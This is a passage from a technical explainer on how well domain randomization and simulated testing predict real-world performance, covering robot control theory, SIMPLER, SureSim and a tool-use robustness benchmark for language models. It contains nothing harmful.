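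For an eight-second episode of 96 steps, the added term is below the trivial limit of 96 points only if τ is below 0.26%. Mechanical systems will rarely meet that condition. If the simulated fingertip stops at exactly 10 mm and the real one at exactly 12 mm, the two positions never coincide and τ is 1, as it would be if the real fingertip stopped at 10.001 mm.

### Stronger results for linear systems

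Theorists can say more when the robot's next state is a linear function of its current state and the command. In the simplest case, a single number x measures how far the system is from its target, and

x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + noise

The engineer doesn't know a exactly and chooses a command u_t = −k x_t. The best choice for keeping x small is k = a. If k differs from a by an error e, the long-run average of x² is 1/(1 − e²) times its minimum. An error of 0.1 raises the average by about 1%, and an error of 0.01 raises it by only 0.01%. A hundred times as much data typically makes the error ten times smaller, which makes the increase about a hundred times smaller.

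In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee, Matni and Pappas (2025) prove that domain randomization can achieve the best possible long-run rate of approach to optimal performance as data accumulate, if the engineer chooses the sampling distribution appropriately. A controller designed for the best single estimate of the system achieves the same rate, so the theorem doesn't show that randomization is better than careful measurement. They also find that robust control, which designs for the worst plausible system, does better when data are scarce.

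The linear case also shows that an average can sometimes reveal a small set of bad environments. When the error e reaches 1, the system is unstable and x grows without limit. The long-run cost in those environments is infinite, which makes the average over p infinite too, however little weight they have. A controller with a finite average cost must therefore stabilize almost every system that p can produce. A low average failure rate doesn't guarantee this, because each failure counts as 1 however bad it is. Even when the average cost is infinite, a finite number of simulated runs can miss the bad environments. If p covers values of a that differ by more than 2, no choice of k stabilizes them all, so every controller of this form has an infinite average cost.

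### Guarantees for new environments from the same source

Majumdar and co-authors use a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes to guarantee how a robot will perform in environments it has not seen. The engineer starts with a probability distribution over policies, chosen before looking at the N training environments. Training changes this distribution, and the robot then draws its policy from the result. In its standard form, the guarantee holds with confidence 1 − δ:

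average failure rate in new environments ≤ average failure rate in training + √( (K + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

K measures how far training moved the distribution over policies, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before training. A policy that fits the training environments very closely usually requires a large K, which loosens the bound. With 1,000 training environments, K equal to 10 and 95% confidence, the added term is 9.3 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 11 million environments. If the policy never fails in training, a sharper version of the theorem requires only about 18,600, which is still six times as many as a separate test of a frozen policy needs. However, the engineer can use the same environments for training and for the guarantee.

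This theorem applies to neural networks and doesn't require a finite diameter. But it assumes that the new environments come from the same distribution as the training environments, which is the typical-draw reading. The assumption is reasonable for some kinds of variation. If a company scans 1,000 randomly chosen apartments in a city, trains a robot in the scans and then sells it in that city, the layouts of its customers' apartments are new draws from the same distribution. The guarantee still doesn't cover the difference between a scan and an apartment, or between the simulated robot and the real one.

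*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu and colleagues, 2023) adds a stage between simulation and deployment to reduce that difference. It describes this stage as fine-tuning in a more accurate simulator. This should make the final training environments more like the real ones, but the guarantee still requires both sets of environments to have the same distribution, which an engineer can't establish from training results alone.

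### A bound that doesn't need an exact match

SPiDR, a method by As and colleagues, drops the requirement that some simulator match the real robot. The policy must maximize reward while keeping a separate cost, such as the number of collisions, within a limit. A cost t steps into the future is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ just below 1, so later costs count for less.

As and colleagues first show that ordinary domain randomization can break the budget even when every simulator is extremely close to reality. Their example amounts to a choice between two buttons, A and B. Either button leads to one of two states. In the first state, the robot earns one point and incurs one unit of cost at every step from then on. In the other state, nothing happens. The chance of reaching the costly state is as follows, where g is a small number:

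| Button | In every simulator | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 + g | 1/2 + 2g |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 + g |

The budget equals the simulated cost of pressing A. Since A yields more reward and is within the budget, the trained policy always presses A. In reality A exceeds the budget, and the only safe policy is to press B every time. This remains true however small g is.

The violation is also small, though. With γ = 0.99 and g = 0.01, the real cost of A is 51.48, about 2% over the budget of 50.49. The example therefore shows that an arbitrarily small mismatch can break a strict limit, but not that it can cause great harm.

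The general bound says how large the violation can be:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + (γL/(1 − γ)) × average W

W is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real predictions of the next state. If each prediction is a pile of sand spread over the possible states, W is the least average distance the sand must move to turn one pile into the other. For the fingertip that stops at 12 mm instead of 10 mm, W is 2 mm, and for the one that stops at 10.001 mm, it is 0.001 mm. Because W shrinks with the error, it is much more useful for mechanical systems than total variation distance. W is averaged over all the simulators and over the states and actions that the policy encounters in them.

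L is the most that the robot's expected future cost can change per unit of distance between states. The proof replaces simulated steps with real ones, one at a time. Each replacement shifts the next state by W on average, and so changes the expected future cost by at most L × W. Adding up these changes over all steps, with later ones counting for less, gives the second term.

In the button example, L is 100. The average W is 0.0001 because the mismatch of 0.01 affects only the first step, which has 1% of the total weight. The second term is therefore 99 × 100 × 0.0001 = 0.99. Adding it to the simulated cost of 50.49 gives exactly the real cost of 51.48, so the bound can't be improved in general.

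Its weakness is that L and W both describe the real robot, so an engineer can't calculate either from simulation alone.

### Estimating the gap from disagreement

SPiDR replaces the unknown term with an estimate from simulation. At every training step, it predicts the next state with several simulators that have different parameters. It then measures how much the predictions vary, multiplies this by a weight λ, and adds the result to the cost. The policy therefore learns to avoid states and actions where the predictions vary widely. In tests on three simulated tasks, eight simulators were enough to keep the policy within budget.

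As and colleagues trained policies with SPiDR entirely in simulation, then tested them on two real robots. A remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal among fixed obstacles, with five trials for each policy. A four-legged Unitree Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, with ten trials for each policy, and moving a joint beyond 75% of its limit counted against its safety budget. On both robots, ordinary domain randomization stayed within the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality, while SPiDR stayed within it in both settings. SPiDR's race car also did better at the task, because the ordinary policy drove fast and overshot the goal.

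The walking robot completed all ten trials without falling, but ten trials are weak evidence about rare failures. RAMU, a competing method, followed the commands in about 12% of trials and fell in the rest. That comparison is probably better evidence about randomization than about SPiDR, because RAMU trained in a single simulated environment.

The team also tested the race car in simulation, which helps separate the two kinds of mismatch. They trained policies with a simple model of the car's motion and tested them with a more realistic one that included tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. Widening the throttle parameter's range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 didn't make ordinary domain randomization safe. SPiDR stayed within the budget, although none of its training simulators included tyre forces.

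This success needs explaining, because disagreement among simulators can't reveal an error they all share. If every simulator's prediction is wrong by the same amount b, the variance of the predictions, and therefore the penalty, is the same however large b is. For the 2018 robot hand, the simulators might all have predicted that a block would slide across the spot where the real palm had its screw hole.

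The likely explanation for the race car is that fast driving makes the outcome more sensitive both to the parameters that the simulators vary and to the tyre forces that they leave out. A policy that avoids disagreement between the simulators drives more slowly, which also reduces the effect of the missing forces. As and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated pole balanced on a cart, where the simulators disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright and any small disturbance mattered. The method can therefore protect against a missing mechanism that causes trouble in the same situations as the varied parameters. A screw hole may not, because a block can catch in it during a slow and otherwise predictable movement.

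The formal guarantee deals with shared errors by assuming that they are small. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

largest W ≤ C₁ × disagreement + C₂ε + terms that shrink as the number of simulators grows

where ε limits how far the real robot's behaviour can be from the average of the simulators. The proof measures this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the real robot can do something that no simulator ever does. A block that jams in a hole breaks the assumption if every simulator gives that outcome zero probability. Even when ε is finite, the term C₂ε stays the same however many simulators the engineer adds, and only real data can show how large it is. SPiDR doesn't require an exact match, then, but it does require a limit on the mismatch that simulation can't supply.

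The weight λ has to cover the whole mismatch, and the button example shows how hard it is to choose. All the simulators there are identical, so their predictions vary only by chance, with a variance of about 1/4 for either button. For γ = 0.99 and g = 0.01, only λ = 3.96 works. With any smaller weight, the trained policy presses A some of the time and exceeds the real budget. With any larger weight, no policy meets the budget in training. The engineer can't work out the right weight from the simulators, because nothing in them shows that the real probabilities are shifted.

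Real tasks are usually more forgiving, but As and colleagues also use the real robot to set the weight. They recommend starting with a large value, running the policy on the robot, and lowering the weight until the real cost is close to the budget. They argue that this keeps the method safe from the first deployment onward, because a large enough initial weight makes the policy cautious and later trials only improve its performance. To choose a large enough weight, the engineer has to know roughly how inaccurate the simulator is, and they suggest relying on prior knowledge for this.

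## How well do simulated test suites predict real success rates?

Most of the policies discussed so far learned in simulation. Many recent policies learn from recordings of real robots instead, and engineers use simulators only to test them. Such a policy was trained on no rendered images, so the simulator is unfamiliar, and a flaw in it can make the policy fail at a task it can do on the real robot. To find out how far to trust simulated scores, engineers run the same policies in simulation and on real robots and compare the results.

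### Three kinds of agreement

Simulated scores can put policies in the right order, rise in step with the real scores, or equal them. Suppose four policies have the real failure rates below, and an engineer tests them in three different simulated suites:

| Policy | Real failure rate | Suite X | Suite Y | Suite Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 12% |
| B | 12% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 10% |
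| C | 30% | 3% | 0.3% | 31% |
| D | 40% | 4% | 20% | 39% |

The usual measure of correlation is Pearson's r, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Suite X has an r of 1 even though all its failure rates are ten times too low, because multiplying every simulated rate by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change r. Suite Y also ranks the policies correctly, but its r is only 0.79 and it puts policy C's failure rate at 0.3% instead of 30%. Suite Z has an r of 0.99 and is never off by more than two percentage points, although it ranks policies A and B in the wrong order.

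X and Y are slightly better than Z for picking the best policy, but only Z is useful for estimating how likely policy A is to fail on the robot. The sampling bound from clean simulated episodes doesn't help with that estimate either, because it covers only the rate in simulation.

She could also measure the ratio of ten in suite X and multiply by it. That works as long as the next policy has the same ratio. But the ratio can change, as it did for the robot hand with the locked wrist, whose real score rose while its simulated score barely changed.

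### SIMPLER

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a collection of simulated environments that is a common starting point for testing manipulation policies. It copies the test set-ups of two real robots, a Google robot and a small arm called WidowX. On the Google robot, each policy tried to pick up an empty Coke can (75 real trials), move one object near another (60), open or close a drawer (54), and put an apple in a drawer (27). The WidowX had four tasks, such as stacking two blocks, with 24 trials each.

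The main comparison on the Google robot involved six policies, all trained on real robot data. Three were versions of Google's RT-1, saved at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end. The others were RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo-Base.

Li and colleagues built the simulated scenes in two ways. In the matched version, they pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated robot and objects, and copied real colours and textures onto them. In the randomized version, they applied domain randomization to testing, using two variations each of the background, lighting, distractors and table texture, and averaged the scores. For both versions, they adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm until it followed recorded commands much as the real arm had.

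The team's stated goal is to compare policies, not to reproduce their real success rates. Besides r, they use a measure called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If R_i is the real success rate of policy i and there are N policies, then

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j ( |R_i − R_j| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0 )

Swapping two policies in the ranking therefore adds little to the MMRV if their real success rates are close, and more if they are far apart. Randomized testing on the object-moving task had an MMRV of 0.111. The published scores imply that this came from a single swap, between Octo-Base (35% real success) and the barely trained RT-1 (1.7%). Each of the two contributes 0.333, the difference between their real success rates, and averaging over all six policies gives 0.667/6, or 0.111.

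Averaged over three of the Google robot's tasks, the results were:

| How the team scored the policies | Pearson's r | MMRV |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting recorded actions, no simulator | 0.31 | 0.375 |
| Randomized scenes | 0.78 | 0.143 |
| Matched scenes | 0.92 | 0.056 |

Both simulated tests predicted real success rates much better than checking a policy's predictions against recordings did, but the test with randomized scenes was less accurate than the one with scenes matched to reality. Li and colleagues attribute this to some policies being sensitive to visual differences from reality, which are larger in the randomized scenes. Averaging over many unrealistic scenes does not cancel the error if most of them make the policy perform worse.

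The success rates in randomized scenes are further from the real ones than the correlations suggest. These are the figures for five of the six policies:

| Policy | Can, real | Can, simulated | Moving objects, real | Moving objects, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 85% | 90% | 63% | 50% |
| RT-1, 15% trained | 92% | 81% | 58% | 45% |
| RT-1-X | 76% | 49% | 45% | 32% |
| RT-2-X | 91% | 82% | 73% | 79% |
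| Octo-Base | 29% | 0.6% | 35% | 3% |

On the can task, the correlation between simulated and real success rates is 0.96 across all six policies, even though Octo-Base succeeded about fifty times as often on the robot as in simulation. Simulation predicted the drawer results less well. The fully trained RT-1 failed on 13% of real drawers and 68% of simulated ones.

Most of these errors make the policy look worse than it is, as expected when the simulator is the unfamiliar environment. In *MolmoB0T*, π0.5, which had trained on real data, also did much worse in simulation than on the robot, though the two tasks weren't identical. But engineers can't count on simulation to err on the safe side, since RT-2-X failed slightly less often in simulation than on the robot when moving objects.

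A high r also depends on including some very weak policies. Among the three best policies on the can task, the correlation between simulated and real success is close to −1. Their real scores differ by no more than chance would explain, so this isn't evidence that the simulator reverses the order. Still, it means the 0.96 gives little assurance when choosing between good policies, as engineers usually have to do near the end of development.

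### Which variations the simulator predicted

Matching the simulated scenes to the real ones brought the success rates closer together. In a test of three policies on the drawers, the average difference between simulated and real success rates fell from 27 percentage points with no matching to 14 with full matching. Matching the drawers and the robot but not the background was worse than no matching, with a difference of 33 points. The team suspects that inconsistencies between parts of a scene disrupt the policies.

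Li and colleagues also tested whether the simulator predicts how changes in the scene affect success. They ran two versions of RT-1 in simulation and in reality while varying the background, lighting, distractors, table texture and camera position. Camera position and table texture mattered most in both. Plain new table colours reduced real success by 4% on average and patterned textures by 25%, compared with 2% and 24% in simulation.

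A further test was more demanding because the simulated result came before the real one. In simulation, Octo-Base never picked up the can when the arm had its original colours, but it succeeded 29% of the time with one of the adjusted versions. RT-1-X was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. The team then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance fell more than RT-1-X's, consistent with the simulation.

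They tested physics less thoroughly and varied it only in simulation. Changing the can's mass, the friction of the gripper's fingers or the friction in the drawer joints altered simulated success by at most 15%, and the simulated scores still correlated well with the real ones. The tasks involved rigid objects and fairly simple contact, so the result may not extend to a hand turning a block.

### Newer simulators

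Later test environments use more content from real scenes. For *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues scanned the room behind their robot arm in 3D and generated a model of each test object from a single photograph. They used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items.

They tested two policies. One was a diffusion policy, a network that generates motions by gradually removing noise from random ones, trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they fine-tuned on seven objects. Both then had to handle the whole collection. A completed task scored 1 and a successful grasp alone scored 0.5, with some finer steps on the real robot. The averages below are for 60 paired tests:

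| Policy | Real mean | Simulated mean | Correlation between pairs | Variance of real scores | Variance of real minus simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.246 | 0.188 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π0, three easier positions | 0.983 | 0.932 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

These correlations compare individual tests of one policy, whereas Li and colleagues compared average scores across policies. A simulator can get a policy's average right without predicting individual tests well. With four starting positions, π0's simulated and real averages were almost equal because the simulator's overestimates and underestimates happened to cancel, but it was only moderately good at predicting which tests would go well.

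In the three easier positions, π0 fell 1.7 points short of a perfect score on the robot and 6.8 points short in simulation. The simulated shortfall is four times the real one, although the two scores differ by only about five points out of 100.

Other teams replace the physics engine with a learned video model, which predicts the camera images that would follow a robot's actions. An engineer can set up a new scene from a picture or a text description, which takes much less work than building a physical simulation. Badithela and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the robot company 1X as evidence that scores from such a model can correlate well with real performance. They also warn that video models can hallucinate and that accurate dynamics remain a major challenge. Such a simulator may have no explicit friction or mass to adjust, so an engineer can't easily look for a setting ξ* that matches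 her robot.

### Correcting a simulated average

If the simulator is biased, an engineer can measure the bias with a few real trials and subtract it. Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, does this with a technique called prediction-powered inference, which statisticians developed for combining a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions:

1. Draw n + N environments at random from the conditions in which the robot will work. An environment might be an object and its position on the table.
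2. Build a simulated copy of each one and run the policy in all the copies. Call the simulated scores f_i.
3. Choose n of the environments at random and run the policy there on the real robot. Call the real scores Y_i.
4. Average the differences Y_i − f_i over these n pairs.
5. Add that average to the simulated average over all n + N environments.

As a formula, the estimate of the real mean is

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ_{pairs} (Y_i − f_i) + (1/(n + N)) Σ_{all} f_i

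On 60 objects, the diffusion policy averaged 0.246 in real trials and 0.188 in simulation, so the correction is 0.058. Its simulated average over those objects and another 700 was about 0.175, and adding the correction gives an estimate of 0.233.

The estimate is correct on average however bad the simulator is, because any bias in the simulated scores appears in both terms with opposite signs. A bad simulator only makes the estimate less precise. With plenty of simulated runs, the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from the differences Y_i − f_i, whose variance is

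σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f

where σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and ρ is the correlation between pairs. Simulation can help only if this is smaller than σ_Y², which requires ρ to be greater than σ_f/(2σ_Y). In the table, it was smaller for the diffusion policy and for π0 with four positions. With the three easier positions it was twice as large as the variance of the real scores, and simulation brought no benefit.

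Badithela and colleagues tried to raise the correlation between simulated and real results without running more real trials. They gave the policy the same random seed in simulation and in reality and, for each real starting position, averaged the results of 20 simulated runs that started within a 2 cm square around it.

Adding simulation to the real trials narrowed the 90% confidence interval for the diffusion policy from 0.187 to 0.16. The team report that this reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. The width of an interval shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so 60 objects with simulation gave about the same precision as 80 without. At five real attempts per object, that is about 100 fewer attempts. For π0 with four positions, the reduction was over 20%.

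These savings are smaller than the variances suggest. For the diffusion policy, the variance fell by almost half, which would normally reduce the number of trials needed by about as much. The savings are probably smaller because the method for calculating the interval has to be valid for small samples, so it must allow for rare, very large corrections.

### What the guarantee rests on

Badithela and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the interval contains the real mean with at least the chosen probability, for any number of real trials. It assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that all the environments are drawn independently from the conditions of interest, but not that the simulator is accurate or that any ξ* exists.

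This correction accounts for structural error in the simulator. Suppose a simulated palm lacks a screw hole that jams the block in a tenth of real trials. About a tenth of the real trials in the paired set would include such jams, and the correction would lower the estimated success rate accordingly. So the guarantee holds even if reality lies outside the simulated envelope, provided the real trials are drawn from the deployment conditions.

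Drawing from those conditions was difficult because the team had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models. They took the additional simulated objects from a different library, after removing shapes and categories unlike their own. In the test with four positions, π0 averaged 0.820 on the simulated copies of the real objects but 0.772 on the library objects. The corrected estimate is therefore about 0.78, although the real average was 0.825. Part of this difference may be chance. But if the library objects are harder, the method moved the estimate in the wrong direction, and the theorem doesn't cover that case because its assumption fails.

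The result also applies only to the conditions the team sampled, which were toy kitchen items on one table in one laboratory. Checking whether simulation predicts a robot's success rate in customers' kitchens would require paired trials in kitchens.

Rare failures are a harder problem for this method. Suppose every trial either succeeds or fails, and the simulator predicts all 60 paired trials correctly. By the formula for clean tests, the engineer can be 95% confident only that the simulator is wrong in fewer than 4.9% of environments. If all those errors are failures that the simulator misses, the real failure rate could be almost five percentage points above the simulated one. A million more simulated runs wouldn't change this. To reduce the possible gap to 0.1 points, she needs about 3,000 paired trials without a disagreement, which is as many real trials as she would need to show a failure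 rate below 0.1% without a simulator.

### Software agents in randomized environments

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to language models that use software tools. The model receives a request, such as adding a lunch to a calendar, and a list of tools with their descriptions. It must reply with the name of the right tool and the right inputs.

The benchmark takes 199 such requests from five existing test sets and changes them in 22 ways to produce 3,522 altered versions. The team tested 21 models. Most were open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the only closed one was OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest current models.

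| What the benchmark changes | Number of types | Example | Usual drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of requests and descriptions | 4 | Typing errors | Under 5 points |
| Available tools | 6 | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points |
| Information about cost and speed | 6 | A costly tool with "Budget" in its name | About 40 points |
| Responses from tools | 6 | The first call times out | About 30 points |

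Larger models were not reliably more robust. For example, LoopTool's 32-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy than its 8-billion-parameter one on both cost information and tool errors.

The team then used domain randomization for training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a published method, but replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with altered ones of the first three kinds. Accuracy on unaltered requests stayed at about 64%, while accuracy on altered ones rose from 40% to 46%. The drop caused by misleading cost information shrank from 45 points to 33.

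The drop caused by tool errors also shrank by about 27%, from 31.5 points to 23.1, although training had included no tool errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater persistence. In the 1,194 tests with a tool error, the model gave up without another call about 240 times, down from 380. Wrong calls rose from 428 to about 460, and successes rose by 106.

A separate experiment better shows how far robustness extends beyond the training variations. Training on altered wording and duplicate tools alone raised accuracy on misleading cost information from 18.8% to 23.0%. Training on a set of the same size that included misleading cost information raised it from 18.8% to 30.3%. Training only on other variations therefore produced a bit more than a third of the gain from including the tested one.

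The scoring makes some of these figures hard to interpret. After a tool error, a model earns credit for calling the correct tool again and none for stopping. That is reasonable after a timeout, but one of the errors reports invalid or expired login credentials, and in real use the right response may be to tell the user. The largest drops came from versions where the correct tool has an abbreviated name. In the published example, the request doesn't mention cost or speed, yet the scorer accepts only the abbreviated tool, not the original. If many of the tests are like this, part of the 40-point drop comes from ambiguous questions.

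The main evidence that the alterations resemble real use is a list of bug reports. The team linked every type of alteration to a GitHub report or published research, reread the reports, and replaced two that didn't fit. They acknowledge that four types have no exact match. Some of the other matches are loose too. All five types of duplicate tool name rest on one report, in which two servers registered the same name and the software froze, but the benchmark tests whether the model picks the right one of the two tools.

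A bug report shows that a problem has happened at least once, but not how often it happens. This supports a limited form of the membership reading, for one kind of problem at a time, but the typical-draw reading also needs frequencies. The benchmark inserts an error into every test in the tool-error group to make models easier to compare. If only one real request in twenty involved any of the 22 problems, the 6-point gain from training would add about 0.3 points to overall accuracy.

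Real use can also involve conditions that none of the alterations cover. All six tool errors produce an error message, so none represents a tool that returns a plausible but false answer. The benchmark also applies only one alteration at a time and covers only single requests, not long tasks in which mistakes build up.

Records of real use would help with both problems. A company could draw a few hundred requests at random from its logs, check the model's responses by hand, and pair each one with a simulated version, as SureSim does for robots. Paired trials should take much less work for software than for a robot arm, since nobody has to reset physical objects between trials.
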